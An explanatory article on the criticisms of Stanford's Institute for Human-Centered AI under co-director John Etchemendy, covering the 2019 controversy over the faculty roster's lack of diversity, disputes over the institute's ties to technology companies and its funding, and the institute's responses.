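# Criticisms of John Etchemendy's Stanford HAI and the responses

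## What is Stanford HAI, and what was Etchemendy's part in it?

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) is a research institute at Stanford University in California. Its members study artificial intelligence (AI) and its effects on people, teach the subject to students, executives and officials, and advise governments on AI policy. HAI opened on 18 March 2019. Its first co-directors were John Etchemendy, a philosopher of logic and former provost of Stanford, and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had run the Stanford AI Lab. Etchemendy no longer holds the post. Critics have objected to the makeup of HAI's faculty, its closeness to technology companies, and the idea of "human-centered" AI. Etchemendy was answering questions on all of these subjects within three months of the launch.

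### What HAI does

Stanford meant HAI to span the whole university. Amy Adams's launch release, *Stanford University launches the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, counted 200 participating faculty from all seven of Stanford's schools. Stanford HAI's *About* page now lists the seven as business, education, engineering, humanities and sciences, law, medicine, and sustainability. In 2019, Stanford planned to hire at least 20 more faculty and to house HAI and a data science institute in a new 200,000-square-foot building.

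Higher Ed Dive, a trade publication on universities, relayed a Washington Post report that Stanford hoped to raise more than $1 billion for HAI's research, events, computing power and recruitment. Adams's release doesn't mention that sum, and the figure doesn't show how much Stanford had raised.

HAI does much of its research by funding teams in other people's labs. According to Adams, it had supported roughly 55 teams by its launch, including ones that worked on refugee resettlement, hospital intensive care, and the effects of driverless vehicles on infrastructure and social governance. HAI also has its own research centers. Researchers at the Center for Research on Foundation Models, which opened in 2021, test and compare the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Those at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab study how AI affects jobs and growth. HAI also publishes the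 AI Index, a yearly statistical survey of the field. In its 2024-25 annual report, HAI counted 440 news stories about the 2025 edition in the first week.

Besides Stanford's students, HAI taught 475 executives and other leaders from more than 70 companies in 2024-25, and 25 congressional staff members attended its annual boot camp on AI. HAI researchers also contributed to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom. HAI says the report became a reference point in the debates that led to SB-53, the state's first significant law on the most advanced AI models.

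### Etchemendy and the co-directorship

Etchemendy earned a doctorate in philosophy at Stanford in 1982 and joined its faculty the next year. His main subjects are logic and the philosophy of language. He chaired the philosophy department, directed the Center for the Study of Language and Information, and served as a senior associate dean, according to the biography on Stanford HAI's *John Etchemendy* page. From September 2000 to January 2017 he was Stanford's twelfth provost, the officer in charge of the university's academic affairs, and nobody has held the job longer.

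Li had the idea for HAI, as she and Etchemendy recount in Stanford HAI's *Opening the Gate* (2019), a letter they both signed the day before the launch. In the summer of 2016, standing in her driveway, Li told Etchemendy, her neighbor, that nearly everyone building AI came from mathematics, computer science or engineering, and that very few were women or came from underrepresented groups. She wanted to bring the humanities and social sciences into technology. In 2017 she took the idea to Stanford's new president, Marc Tessier-Lavigne, and developed it with two computer scientists, James Landay and Christopher Manning. When Etchemendy stepped down as provost that year, she asked him to run the project with her.

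According to HAI's founding letter, Li and Etchemendy recruited four more professors to the leadership, from bioengineering, economics, applied physics and political science. With the encouragement of several deans, the group then won over colleagues across the university. As co-directors, Li and Etchemendy also set out HAI's principles and signed its public letters. They did not explain in the founding letter who decided what, which makes it harder to hold Etchemendy to account for particular decisions. The views in a letter they both signed are his as well as hers, but a decision about hiring or money may have been mostly hers, mostly his, or a dean's.

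He was, however, one of the two people who answered for HAI in public, so critics had good reason to direct their complaints to him. His description of its purpose also invited questions about companies. In Adams's release, he said HAI's "biggest role" would be to reach out to universities, companies, governments and civil society and help them deal with the problems AI raises as it spreads. He said HAI did not have the answers and would bring the parties together to look for them. Two months later, a reporter asked him about HAI's diversity, its dealings with business, and the fear that machines will outgrow human control. Times Higher Education's *Stanford aims to keep its brainchild AI on straight and narrow* (2019) contains his replies, which are among his clearest individual statements on the criticisms.

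### What "human-centered AI" means

HAI uses "human-centered AI" to mean AI that is guided by its human impact, inspired by human intelligence and designed to augment people, not replace them. Li and Etchemendy published a first version of these three ideas in Stanford HAI's *Introducing Stanford's Human-Centered AI Initiative* in October 2018. By the institute's launch, they had matched the ideas to its initials.

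The H stands for human impact. Researchers should study and forecast how AI affects people and societies, and developers should use the findings to guide their work. This part needs economists, lawyers and historians as well as engineers.

The A stands for augmenting, meaning that AI should add to what a person can do. HAI recently publicized a good example, a video system that watches intensive care patients around the clock, tracks their activity, and helps doctors notice subtle signs of delirium, a sudden state of confusion. The doctor still diagnoses and treats the patient, but with better information. A driverless truck, by contrast, leaves the driver with nothing to do if it carries the same freight over the same road. Newsom raised this worry at HAI's launch, saying that trucking, logistics and warehousing, the second-fastest-growing industry in California's Imperial County, might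 be at the greatest risk from automation, according to The Stanford Daily's *Bill Gates, Gov. Gavin Newsom speak at unveiling* (2019).

The line between augmenting people and replacing them is less firm than these cases suggest. Suppose a hospital installs the delirium monitor and then puts fewer nurses on the ward at night. The same machine has augmented a doctor and replaced a nurse because of how the hospital chose to use it. The Gradient's *Stanford's Human-Centered AI Launch Symposium* reports that one of the launch speakers, Justine Cassell of Carnegie Mellon University, called "augmentation" a positive buzzword that often misdescribes how people and AI interact. She thought the word could fit where the AI is a tool, but that "collaboration" or even "competition" might be more accurate where people interact with it socially.

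The I in HAI stands for intelligence, and the definition includes a commitment to make AI more capable, alongside the commitments about how people should use it. Li and Etchemendy wrote in the founding letter that "we must develop Intelligence as subtle and nuanced as human intelligence", with inspiration from neuroscience and psychology. This part is easy to misread because "human-centered" may suggest keeping machines modest. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, later wrote that HAI's goal was not to create AI that rivals humans in intelligence.

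### Who runs HAI and who pays for it

HAI's professors are based in other parts of the university and also hold a title at HAI. Stanford HAI's *People of HAI* page lists professors from departments such as physics, law, music and English. A director, or for most of HAI's history two or three co-directors, leads the institute alongside an executive director. Faculty associate directors rank below them. When Stanford HAI announced three new associate directors, it gave them three-year terms and said they would help manage HAI's strategic direction, lead events, and lend their expertise to journalists and policymakers. The next levels are the senior fellows and a much wider network of affiliated faculty and other scholars, which had grown to more than 400 people by May 2026.

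The advisory council is outside this structure. Its members are outsiders and Stanford figures, with technology executives and investors prominent among them, and they advise HAI's directors. John Hennessy, a former Stanford president who now co-chairs the council, described its role in Stanford HAI's *Why Stanford Is Restructuring For AI’s Next Era* (2026), an interview about HAI's reorganization. He said it would offer an outside perspective and help "identify and secure the resources" HAI needs, which makes it partly a fundraising body. He did not mention any power to approve or stop research.

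Companies can also pay to join HAI's corporate programs, through which they support and take part in research and education. HAI started its corporate affiliate program in 2022, with the consulting firm Accenture as the founding member. HAI provided Accenture's clients in Abu Dhabi and Singapore with tailored executive courses. In 2024-25, HAI funded more than 50 new research projects through its industry programs, benefiting more than 40 Stanford faculty.

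Much of the argument about HAI's independence depends on the legal form in which outside money reaches the university. A gift is money given without a contract for specified research results. Sponsored research is paid for under an agreement between a funder and the university. For example, a software company that wants to help with AI in hospitals could give Stanford $1 million for work on AI and health and let the professors decide what to study and publish. That would be a gift, even though the company had named the general subject. If the company instead signed an agreement for a particular lab to test a particular diagnostic tool and report back by a certain date, that would be sponsored research. A donor has no contract to enforce, though a professor who hopes for another gift may still care what the donor thinks. A corporate membership is harder to classify, because the company pays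 and also takes part in the work.

HAI keeps the categories apart in its accounts, where sponsored research has its own line and gifts share one with "other income".

### The change of leadership in 2026

Etchemendy was co-director for at least six years. Li was on leave for part of that time, and Stanford HAI's *Leadership* page from about February 2025 lists Landay as acting co-director alongside Etchemendy and Li. Landay was a full co-director by the 2024-25 annual report, and all three signed its opening letter. They wrote that HAI would join forces in the coming year with Stanford Data Science, the university's data science initiative, and called this the most significant structural change since HAI's founding.

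Stanford announced the merger on 4 May 2026. The combined institute kept the HAI name, with Landay as its only director. Li became co-chair of the advisory council with Hennessy and took a new post as special advisor on AI to Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin. Etchemendy would "continue as a senior fellow and advisor", according to Stanford University's *Stanford merges AI and data science efforts under single institute*. HAI still listed him as a senior fellow in November 2026.

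Stanford's announcement gives neither a date nor a reason for the end of Etchemendy's term as co-director. It describes Landay as "continuing" as director, so the change probably came before the merger became public. Stanford HAI's *James Landay* page offers weak evidence of the timing. The captions to his press appearances call him "Co-Director" for an article of 23 January 2026 and "Director" for one of 2 April, so his title changed between those dates if the captions are accurate. This does not establish that Etchemendy left on the same day, or whether he retired from the role, reached the end of a fixed term, or gave it up to make way for the merger. In the interview about the reorganization, Landay spoke warmly of him as one of several people whose "vision and leadership" had made the merger possible. Nothing in the announcement connects Etchemendy's departure with the criticisms of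 HAI.

### The three criticisms

Critics said HAI's faculty roster at launch was overwhelmingly white and male. They said HAI was too close to the technology companies it studied, whose executives advised it and whose money helped support it. They also said the "human-centered" framing let HAI avoid harder safety questions, above all catastrophic risk (the risk of very large harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it).

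## Why was the 2019 faculty roster criticized, and what changed afterward?

Critics judged HAI's faculty roster by HAI's own standard. In *Letter from the Denning Co-Directors*, Li and Etchemendy wrote that "the creators and designers of AI must be broadly representative of humanity". They said this meant diversity of gender, ethnicity, nationality, culture, age and academic discipline. Li made the same point at the launch on Monday, 18 March 2019, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford’s New Institute Will Unite Humanities and Computer Science* (2019). By Thursday, people were comparing the letter's sentence with the names on HAI's faculty page.

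### The launch week

Figures on the roster were circulating before the launch. Slashdot's *Stanford Unveils New AI Institute* (2019), a news summary that readers were discussing by 16 March, reported that women made up 18 percent of the faculty and white people about three quarters.

The argument began to spread on 21 March, when cybersecurity executive Chad Loder posted about HAI on Twitter. Loder quoted the institute's sentence about representing humanity, noted that it listed 121 faculty members, and added, "Not a single faculty member is Black." Packt Hub, a technology news site, reproduced the post in full.

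A reporter for the technology site Gizmodo emailed Stanford that morning. Soon afterward, HAI's page included Juliana Bidadanure, an assistant professor of philosophy, who was missing from a copy archived before the email. According to Gizmodo's *Stanford’s New Institute to Ensure AI Is ‘Representative of Humanity’ Mostly Staffed*, her name and then her biography went up while the reporter was still writing. The article doesn't state Bidadanure's race, but it presents the change as a reaction to Loder's complaint and calls it "a weird feat of public relations".

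HAI may simply have forgotten to list Bidadanure and noticed only when the omission became embarrassing. She had spoken at its opening event that week, so she did have a connection with the institute. The page was also plainly incomplete, since it listed 121 faculty and Adams had counted 200 participating faculty in the launch release. Still, HAI added her within hours of a reporter's email, and Stanford did not answer Gizmodo's questions.

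### What the counts show

Quartz's *Stanford’s new AI institute is inadvertently showcasing one of tech’s biggest problems* gave another count. The published figures are:

| Who counted | People counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report carried by Slashdot | Not given | 18% women, about three quarters white |
| Loder | 121 | No Black faculty members |
| Quartz | 121 | More than 100 appeared white, most were male |
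| Gizmodo | 114 | 72 white men (63%) |

Neither Quartz nor Gizmodo explained why their totals differ. The page was changing on the day Gizmodo wrote about it, and Gizmodo described its 114 people as "total staffers", so the two outlets may have used different versions of the page or included different kinds of people. The figure of 200 covers everyone who had agreed to give HAI at least part of their time. Roughly 80 of those people weren't on the page, and their makeup is unknown. Loder's finding therefore applies only to the people listed and doesn't prove that HAI had no Black participants.

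Counting by appearance also has limits, because an observer can easily misjudge someone of mixed ancestry and can't see how a person identifies. The Slashdot figure of three quarters white and the Quartz figure of more than 100 out of 121, or at least 83 percent, differ by about ten people, which gives some idea of the error. Mistakes on that scale would not change the finding that white men dominated the roster, though a single mistake would refute a claim of zero. But HAI had good reason to correct Loder if that claim was wrong, and its public statements that week did not dispute it.

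By Gizmodo's figures, the roster did include 42 people who were women, people of color, or both. Li co-directed the institute, and the economist Susan Athey was one of its six associate directors.

The gender figures suggest that HAI's roster did not simply reflect the wider university. Women made up 30 percent of Stanford's professors in 2019-20, according to Stanford University, but 18 percent of HAI's roster. HAI meant to bring in lawyers, historians and education researchers, yet its share of women was much closer to that of AI as a field. Fewer than 20 percent of AI professors were women, according to the AI Index data that Quartz cited. Race is harder to compare, partly because the press counts of HAI relied on observers' impressions. Underrepresented minorities made up 8 percent of Stanford's professors in 2019-20, according to Stanford University. Stanford University (2022) counted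 1,497 white professors out of 2,288 in 2021, or 65 percent, but had no racial data for another 153.

### Why critics thought it mattered

The simplest complaint was that HAI had said AI's designers must represent humanity and then presented a group that didn't. Li had proposed HAI partly because of this imbalance among AI's designers, yet after nearly three years of planning the founders had assembled a faculty with the same problem. That makes the complaint reasonable even if HAI's statement can be read as describing everyone who makes AI, not as a commitment about its own first faculty page.

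Gizmodo also argued that software can cause harm by treating groups differently in policing, housing or hiring, and that a team with nobody from the affected group may be slower to notice. Quartz pointed to work by MIT researcher Joy Buolamwini, who had shown that facial recognition was markedly worse at identifying people of color. Developers might never notice that fault if the software always recognizes their own faces.

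This is an empirical claim, and neither article offered evidence that HAI's own research had missed anything. A mostly white faculty can evidently support research on bias. HAI was already funding work on gender and ethnic bias in algorithms, according to its founding letter, and at the launch the researcher Kate Crawford described a study of police software that relied on data from racially biased and sometimes unlawful policing.

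The argument is stronger when it concerns which questions professors take seriously. Speaking in Berkeley the week HAI launched, Safiya Noble, who wrote *Algorithms of Oppression*, recalled how hard it had been in 2010 to find people for a dissertation committee who would say publicly that technology can discriminate. Most people told her it was "just math". Noble's experience is only one case, but it shows how a shortage of sympathetic senior academics can delay a line of research.

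Rumman Chowdhury, who led Accenture's work on responsible AI, had a different concern, "the erasure of all the women and women of color" who had built the field of AI ethics. She told Quartz that women had done much of early computing when people saw it as typing, but were left out of its history once it brought money and power. She thought the same was happening again. Women of color had been making these arguments for years, she said, but there was "suddenly" a movement for human-centric AI now that the problems were costing Silicon Valley money.

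Hiring alone wouldn't address Chowdhury's criticism, because HAI could have recruited a balanced faculty and still presented other people's ideas as its own discovery. Credit, invitations and money for the people who developed those ideas first would help. HAI's launch was mixed in this respect. Crawford, a co-founder of the AI Now research institute, was one of the speakers. But the 19 distinguished fellows named in Adams's release include none of the women Quartz credited with this work, among them Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, a co-founder of the group Black in AI.

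The criticism reached the British press a week later, when the Guardian article *‘Bias deep inside the code’* (Levin, 2019) quoted Kristian Lum, the lead statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. She worried that if HAI could overlook representation, its other commitments might also be "empty PR spin", and the institute a "vanity project". A careless faculty page is weak evidence about an institute's sincerity compared with what HAI did over the following years.

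### HAI's answers

HAI replied with two unsigned statements, one to Gizmodo on 22 March and one to Quartz through a spokesperson. Etchemendy took a question about diversity in his Times Higher Education interview, but he does not appear to have commented on record about Loder's post or Bidadanure's late listing. The statements are best treated as the institute's position rather than his own words.

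HAI conceded the main point, telling Gizmodo, "We agree we're not where we should be," but added that it was "extremely proud" of the faculty it had brought together. It told Quartz that the problem would take years to fix. HAI could easily have disputed the counts, and it deserves some credit for not doing so.

HAI told both outlets that it was hiring 20 new faculty, and told Gizmodo that diversity was a top priority in the search. But Stanford had planned these hires before anyone complained, and Adams's release mentions a particular interest in people who work between disciplines but does not mention race or gender. The plan was also too small to change the faculty's makeup quickly. Even if none of the 20 had been a white man, the share of white men in Gizmodo's count would have dropped only from 63 to 54 percent.

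HAI also pointed to AI4ALL, a nonprofit that began at Stanford and introduces students from underrepresented groups to AI. It told Gizmodo that getting more people into science and engineering was important to the long-term solution. HAI had committed to this before the criticism, when its founding letter announced a summer research internship for the program's graduates. But it was a weak answer to Loder, because a high school student who joins AI4ALL is more than a decade away from a professorship. A shortage of engineers also can't explain a roster drawn from all seven schools, and Bidadanure's case showed that HAI had not listed everyone already working with it.

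A Stanford spokesperson told Quartz that HAI's leadership team was 30 percent female and that a woman had co-founded the institute. Adams's release lists two co-directors and six associate directors. Two of these eight people, Li and Athey, were women. That is 25 percent, so the spokesperson presumably counted some senior staff too. The figure does not cover race, which was the subject of Loder's post.

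### What HAI did next

In December 2019, HAI appointed two more associate directors, Michele Elam and Daniel Ho. Elam is an English professor who studies how changing ideas of race and gender appear in literature and culture, and she sat on the advisory board of Stanford's program in African and African American Studies. Ho is a law professor whose subjects include antidiscrimination law. In Stanford HAI's *HAI Welcomes New Associate Directors* (2019), Etchemendy praised their backgrounds in the humanities, social science and law and their record of working across disciplines. He did not mention the roster, and the announcement does not present the appointments as a response to it.

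Elam's post gave her some influence over hiring and funding. In 2021-22 she served on the committees that chose HAI's junior fellows and the winners of its largest grants, according to Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2022* (2022). She also taught two courses on human-centered AI that covered race, gender and disability.

HAI also built new programs. In its 2019-20 report, it named four practitioner fellows whom it supported jointly with Stanford's Center for Comparative Studies in Race and Ethnicity. The two organizations later added a graduate fellowship in technology and racial equity. One practitioner fellow, Jazmia Henry, collected more than 141,000 words of African American Vernacular English so that developers could build language software that handles the dialect better. Her project fits the argument about detecting harm, because HAI's own account of its launch had mentioned voice recognition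 that understood only standard American English. However, the fellowships are temporary and are not faculty posts.

The 2019-20 report also announced a stronger values statement and an "ongoing assessment" of HAI's efforts to promote equity. A later copy of the statement, Stanford HAI's *Values*, says that AI and academia "do not yet reflect this diversity" and that HAI aims "to decrease the disparity". It acknowledges the shortfall more openly than the launch letter did, but demands less. The letter said what AI's creators *must* be, while the statement gives an aim with no target or date. The statement also describes the shortfall as one in AI and academia, without mentioning HAI's own faculty.

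The roster came up again in August 2021, at a workshop held by HAI's new Center for Research on Foundation Models. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team and now worked at the AI company Hugging Face, gave a talk titled "Cementing a Foundation of Inequity in AI". By one attendee's account, she scrolled through HAI's list of people and remarked on how homogeneous its founding faculty had been. She did not think anyone had intended this, but she objected that leaving unconscious bias unexamined still signals to some people that they are less welcome. She also said the workshop was more inclusive.

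HAI may well have filled all 20 promised posts, but it does not appear to have published a count. The 2022 report names three junior faculty recruits, Hariharan Subramonyam, Johannes Eichstaedt and Shriti Raj. Raj was recruited through a search that Etchemendy co-chaired. When Stanford University announced the 2026 merger, it said only that HAI had "hired junior and senior faculty".

In November 2023, Elam, Ho and the political scientist Rob Reich stepped down as associate directors and became senior fellows, as Stanford HAI (2023) announced. By November 2026, Ho and Reich were associate directors again, and Elam had taken a university post overseeing AI in undergraduate education. Judging by names, one of the six associate directors at the launch was a woman, compared with one of the seven on Stanford HAI's leadership page of about February 2025 and four of the twelve on its list of November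 2026. By then one man, Landay, led the institute in place of a man and a woman.

These numbers are small and don't cover race. Stanford publishes university-wide figures on the race and gender of its professors, so it should be possible to produce comparable figures for HAI's affiliated faculty. HAI appears never to have released any, so there is no good way to tell whether its current network of more than 400 scholars is more representative than the 121 people Loder counted.

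## Is HAI independent of the technology companies that advise and fund it?

HAI has always been open about the technology executives who advise it and the technology companies that help fund it. Critics and HAI's leaders disagree about whether those ties affect whom HAI invites to speak and what its researchers study. The disagreement became public in September 2019, six months after HAI's launch, over one invited speaker.

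### The Schmidt invitation

HAI invited former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt to give a keynote speech at its conference on AI ethics, policy and governance, planned for 28 October 2019. Jack Poulson, who had taught mathematics at Stanford before becoming a researcher at Google, asked HAI to withdraw the invitation. He had publicly resigned from Google after reports that it was building a censored search engine for China. More than 40 people co-signed his letter, which accused Schmidt of abetting the censorship of human rights information in China and of failing to hold a senior Google executive accountable for verified sexual harassment claims, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford AI Conference draws criticism for inviting former Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (2019). Schmidt did not respond to the newspaper.

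HAI refused. It told the technology site The Verge that it wanted open debate and that dropping any speaker would be "anathema to the purpose of the conference". Rob Reich, then an associate director, wrote to Poulson and encouraged him to come and challenge Schmidt on the record. He pointed out that Schmidt would share his session with Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who wanted stricter regulation of big data. Reich also argued that an invitation is not an endorsement, and that HAI was no more directing its prestige toward Schmidt than toward Poulson.

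Poulson answered that he did not mind Schmidt attending. He objected to the keynote because it would "empower and elevate Mr. Schmidt over his academic critics", who would have to wait in line to ask a question. At a roundtable, they could argue with him as equals. This is a good reply to Reich, because open debate is a reason to let Schmidt speak but doesn't settle who should get the keynote. By offering it to Schmidt, HAI was giving him more prestige than his critics, whether or not it agreed with him.

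The list of speakers made matters worse. When Poulson published his letter, HAI's events page listed four keynote speakers, and the Daily counted three as technology executives: Schmidt, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and DJ Patil, who had been LinkedIn's chief scientist and later the US government's chief data scientist. HAI then added the facial recognition researcher Joy Buolamwini and the artist Stephanie Dinkins. Etchemendy told the Daily that HAI had invited both women before the letter and listed speakers only once they confirmed. HAI's deputy director, Michael Sellitto, produced a copy of the conference page from 9 August that already listed Buolamwini, which supports Etchemendy's account of her invitation but not of Dinkins's. Poulson called the new list a "marked improvement".

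Li and Etchemendy opened the conference before 900 people, according to Jung, Hampel and colleagues' *HAI convenes tech luminaries to talk 'ethics, policy and governance'* (2019). Schmidt talked about earlier diagnosis of disease and automatic video captions. He said that governments and companies should identify bias in data, and that researchers should cooperate with their counterparts in China. Schaake, who spoke after him, blamed many current problems on too little regulation and said that a few actors held a lot of power, according to The Stanford Daily's *HAI 2019 Fall Conference* (2019). She also found it ironic that companies warning about Chinese dominance were sending data to Beijing.

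So at least one critic of the industry spoke from the same stage as Schmidt. HAI later made Schaake its international policy fellow, and she still held that position in 2024-25. Poulson, however, had in mind critics who were more vulnerable than a former member of parliament.

### The advisory council

Poulson's larger complaint was about HAI's advisory council. Its members included Jeff Dean, the head of AI at Google; John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet; Marissa Mayer, who had run Google's search products; and Ram Shriram, a founding member of Google's board. According to SiliconANGLE (2019), Schmidt was also on the council when HAI launched, so HAI had given a keynote slot to one of its own advisers.

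These five people were also on the 16-member task force that Stanford HAI credited in the program for its launch. The task force also included people from Microsoft and Facebook, but nearly a third of its members had held senior jobs or board seats at Google or Alphabet. Li had just spent two years as chief AI scientist at Google's cloud business.

Poulson feared that Stanford was building a forum "entirely controlled by Silicon Valley executives" that people would still trust as a fair broker in debates about regulation. "Entirely controlled" overstates the power of HAI's council, which, as far as is known, only advises and helps raise money.

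Etchemendy replied by email that Poulson had given "no concrete evidence" that HAI had unfairly favored the industry's views at its launch or in planning the conference. He had a point, because Poulson had mostly listed connections, and HAI's launch had included a prominent critic, Kate Crawford. But people normally object to a conflict of interest without waiting for proof of harm. A judge who owns shares in a company, for example, is expected to step aside from its case. By that standard, it was fair to criticize the council's membership.

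### Etchemendy's essay

Etchemendy gave a fuller answer in Stanford HAI's *On Independence and Influence*, published on 10 October 2019. He is the only named contributor, so the essay is the best evidence of his own position. Universities were under pressure over their donors that autumn. The MIT Media Lab was in turmoil over money from Jeffrey Epstein, and VentureBeat had discussed that scandal and the Schmidt dispute together. Etchemendy named neither controversy. He welcomed scrutiny of HAI "even when it identifies our own shortcomings", but did not say what the shortcomings were.

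He wrote that HAI was seeking money from five sources: federal research funding, foundations, individual philanthropy, corporate philanthropy, and corporate research grants. Drawing on all five would keep HAI from depending on any one of them. This is sensible protection against a single company that threatens to withdraw its support, but it is weaker against an interest that many funders share. Google and Microsoft compete, but both might dislike the same proposed law, and so might a donor who made a fortune in technology.

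Etchemendy also claimed that HAI had "complete intellectual and operational independence." He wrote that no outside body set its research agenda or determined the outcome or publication of its research, and that HAI made its own decisions about employment, events and policy recommendations.

His last argument was that HAI must represent technology companies' perspective fairly alongside their critics', because the companies will drive AI's effects on people more directly than anyone else. This is a persuasive reason to invite executives to conferences, and even to ask their advice, but not to take their money. HAI could listen to Google at every event it holds without accepting its funding.

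Etchemendy referred readers to a separate fundraising policy for the details, and Stanford HAI summarized the policy's main commitments in its values statement. HAI says it accepts no funding that would affect its ability to work "free of external interference", and that it tells every funder so. It also says it protects its researchers' independence, including their "individual funding relationships", which suggests that it doesn't police the grants professors obtain for themselves. Finally, it promises to be "transparent about sources of funding". Anyone can check that last promise, but an outsider can't easily check the first commitment because HAI itself judges whether a gift would interfere with its work.

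### Undisclosed donors

In 2020, Stanford undergraduate Matthew Frank complained in the student magazine Stanford Politics that HAI's website did not give its exact funding sources, although Google, IBM and Microsoft were all affiliated with it, and that the amounts each company gave were private. Stanford's Center for AI Safety, by contrast, listed corporate supporters such as Intel and Nvidia.

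Frank did not show that a donor had influenced any HAI research. His example came from Oxford, where a team with Google funding argued in 2017 that European law gave people no right to an explanation of decisions machines made about them. Other researchers disputed the paper and warned that the grant might have affected its conclusions. Frank wrote that it was "not difficult to imagine" the same thing happening at HAI, and that possibility is a reason for disclosure.

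A university representative told The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, that Stanford's longstanding practice is not to disclose donors' names or gift details without the donor's authorization. A donor can therefore keep a gift to HAI private even though HAI has promised transparency. HAI could prevent this by accepting corporate gifts only from donors who consent to disclosure.

### How money can affect the choice of questions

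Frank drew on research by Mohamed Abdalla, then a doctoral student at the University of Toronto. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compared the technology industry's funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. Abdalla and Abdalla listed the tenure-track research professors in computer science at Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Toronto, and searched the professors' websites and CVs for grants or awards from any of 14 large technology companies.

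| Professors who had ever received direct company funding | Yes | No | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four universities | 77 | 72 | 118 |
| Stanford | 20 | 16 | 25 |
| AI ethics authors, all four universities | 19 | 14 | 16 |
| AI ethics authors, Stanford | 6 | 2 | 3 |

Abdalla and Abdalla found that 77 of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, or 52 percent, had received funding from the companies. Because some professors' funding is unknown, the true share at Stanford could be anywhere from 33 to 74 percent, even if every CV was complete. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted past jobs, internships and graduate funding, 32 of the 33 ethics authors with known histories had some financial tie to the companies.

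These numbers measure how common the ties were, but not what effect they had. A professor who won one small award 15 years earlier counts the same as one whose lab depends on Google today. Abdalla and Abdalla said they could not prove that companies intended to influence anyone, and they warned against generalizing from four elite universities. They also studied only computer science departments, and many HAI faculty work in other departments.

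Their more important argument is about agenda influence, a funder's effect on which questions researchers study rather than on what they find. Cigarette makers set up a council in the 1950s to pay for independent research on tobacco and health. By 1986 it had spent more than $130 million, and much of the science was good. But most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, and the people in charge, often lawyers, refused proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. A biologist could use this money to study the basic science of cancer and publish every result honestly, and the industry would still benefit because the biologist wasn't studying cigarettes.

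Something similar could happen at HAI without any bad intent. Suppose companies pay for ten projects on making chatbots more useful to customers, and nobody pays for a study of whether too few companies control the chatbot market. Professors need grants to support their students, so some will move toward the funded subject. All ten papers may be correct, but HAI will still have neglected the question about market control. A promise not to interfere with findings doesn't prevent this, because the funding affects which subjects professors study.

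Etchemendy's pledge covered more than HAI's findings, since he also wrote that no outside entity sets the institute's agenda. This rules out a company dictating what HAI studies, but not professors and directors considering what funders will support when they make their own choices.

Abdalla and Abdalla thought disclosure was not enough and favored ending or severely cutting back financial relationships between companies and academics. But they conceded that researchers can hardly do critical work on company systems without access that the companies control, which helps Etchemendy's case.

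### What HAI's accounts show

HAI publishes its total income, but the categories are too broad to show how much comes from companies.

| | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts and other income | $56.8 million | $30.3 million |
| Endowment payouts | $2.3 million | $4.6 million |
| Sponsored research | $2.6 million | $1.4 million |
| Cloud credits (in kind) | $3.2 million | Not listed as income |
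| **Total income** | **$64.9 million** | **$36.2 million** |
| **Total spending** | **$27.3 million** | **$34.5 million** |

"Gifts and other income" made up 88 percent of the total in fiscal 2022 and 83.5 percent in fiscal 2025. This category isn't broken down into companies and individuals. It may also include company membership fees as "other income", because Stanford University's *Gift Acceptance and Processing* (2021) allows donors only recognition in return, and members expect more. The only clearly corporate item is the $3.2 million in cloud credits (free computing time) from Google and Microsoft. Frank's complaint about undisclosed amounts therefore still applied to the accounts HAI published five years later.

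The 2025 report also gives a larger figure for industry money. Stanford HAI said it had "secured" $22 million for research projects and industry collaborations through its industry programs. That equals 61 percent of the year's income, but it may not all be part of that income, because the money could arrive over several years and some could go directly to other parts of Stanford. Still, the figure suggests that corporate money is more than a minor supplement.

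In fiscal 2022, Stanford HAI awarded $11.1 million in research grants. Of that, $6 million, or 54 percent, came through a program funded by a gift from Michelle Yee and Reid Hoffman, who chaired the advisory council at the time. Another 28 percent consisted of cloud credits, and the remaining 18 percent went to HAI's ordinary seed grants. By fiscal 2025, cloud credits had fallen to 7 percent of the grants, but the Hoffman-Yee program still accounted for 53 percent.

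This fits poorly with Etchemendy's aim of not depending on any single source, at least for grants. But the proposals went through faculty review and a separate review of their ethics and effects on society, so Hoffman did not simply pick the winners. One winning team in 2022 was studying how to build social values into social media algorithms, which would not obviously benefit Hoffman as a co-founder of LinkedIn. Separating companies from individuals in the accounts would only partly answer the critics, because Hoffman's gift counts as individual philanthropy even though he made his career in the technology industry.

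### What corporate members get

HAI's offers to companies are harder to reconcile with Etchemendy's essay than its accounts are. In a brochure for its industry program, HAI offered companies "a measurable return on contribution" and collaboration with faculty on research that would "align with specific member priorities". Under the terms in Stanford HAI (2022), an affiliate paying $1 million a year received a $400,000 "Stanford wallet" to use on activities at the university, a seat in each executive course, and acknowledgment at HAI's major public events.

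A separate program for founding members distributed almost $1.5 million to Stanford faculty and programs in 2021-22. In that year's annual report, Google's Jeff Dean praised the program for allowing "customizable, project-based collaborations" with Google staff. Dean had been one of the council members Poulson named, so he had both advised HAI and spoken for one of its paying members. An IBM executive said IBM researchers were publishing with Stanford faculty.

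This arrangement gives members influence over what HAI studies by design, because HAI matches projects to their priorities. However, professors can decline to take part, and $1.5 million is small compared with the $14 million HAI spent on research that year.

The subjects of the work support the same conclusion. HAI's industry-funded projects in 2024-25 included work on financial technology, insurance and marketing. The affiliate program supported a paper on statistical arbitrage, a way of trading on temporary price differences between related securities. Etchemendy had written in 2019 that HAI funds applications of AI only if they aim, directly or indirectly, to enhance human wellbeing. That rule would exclude very little if it allowed the arbitrage paper on the grounds that more accurate prices help everyone indirectly. The program also supported a paper on how decentralized organizations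 can govern AI responsibly, which fits HAI's stated purpose much better.

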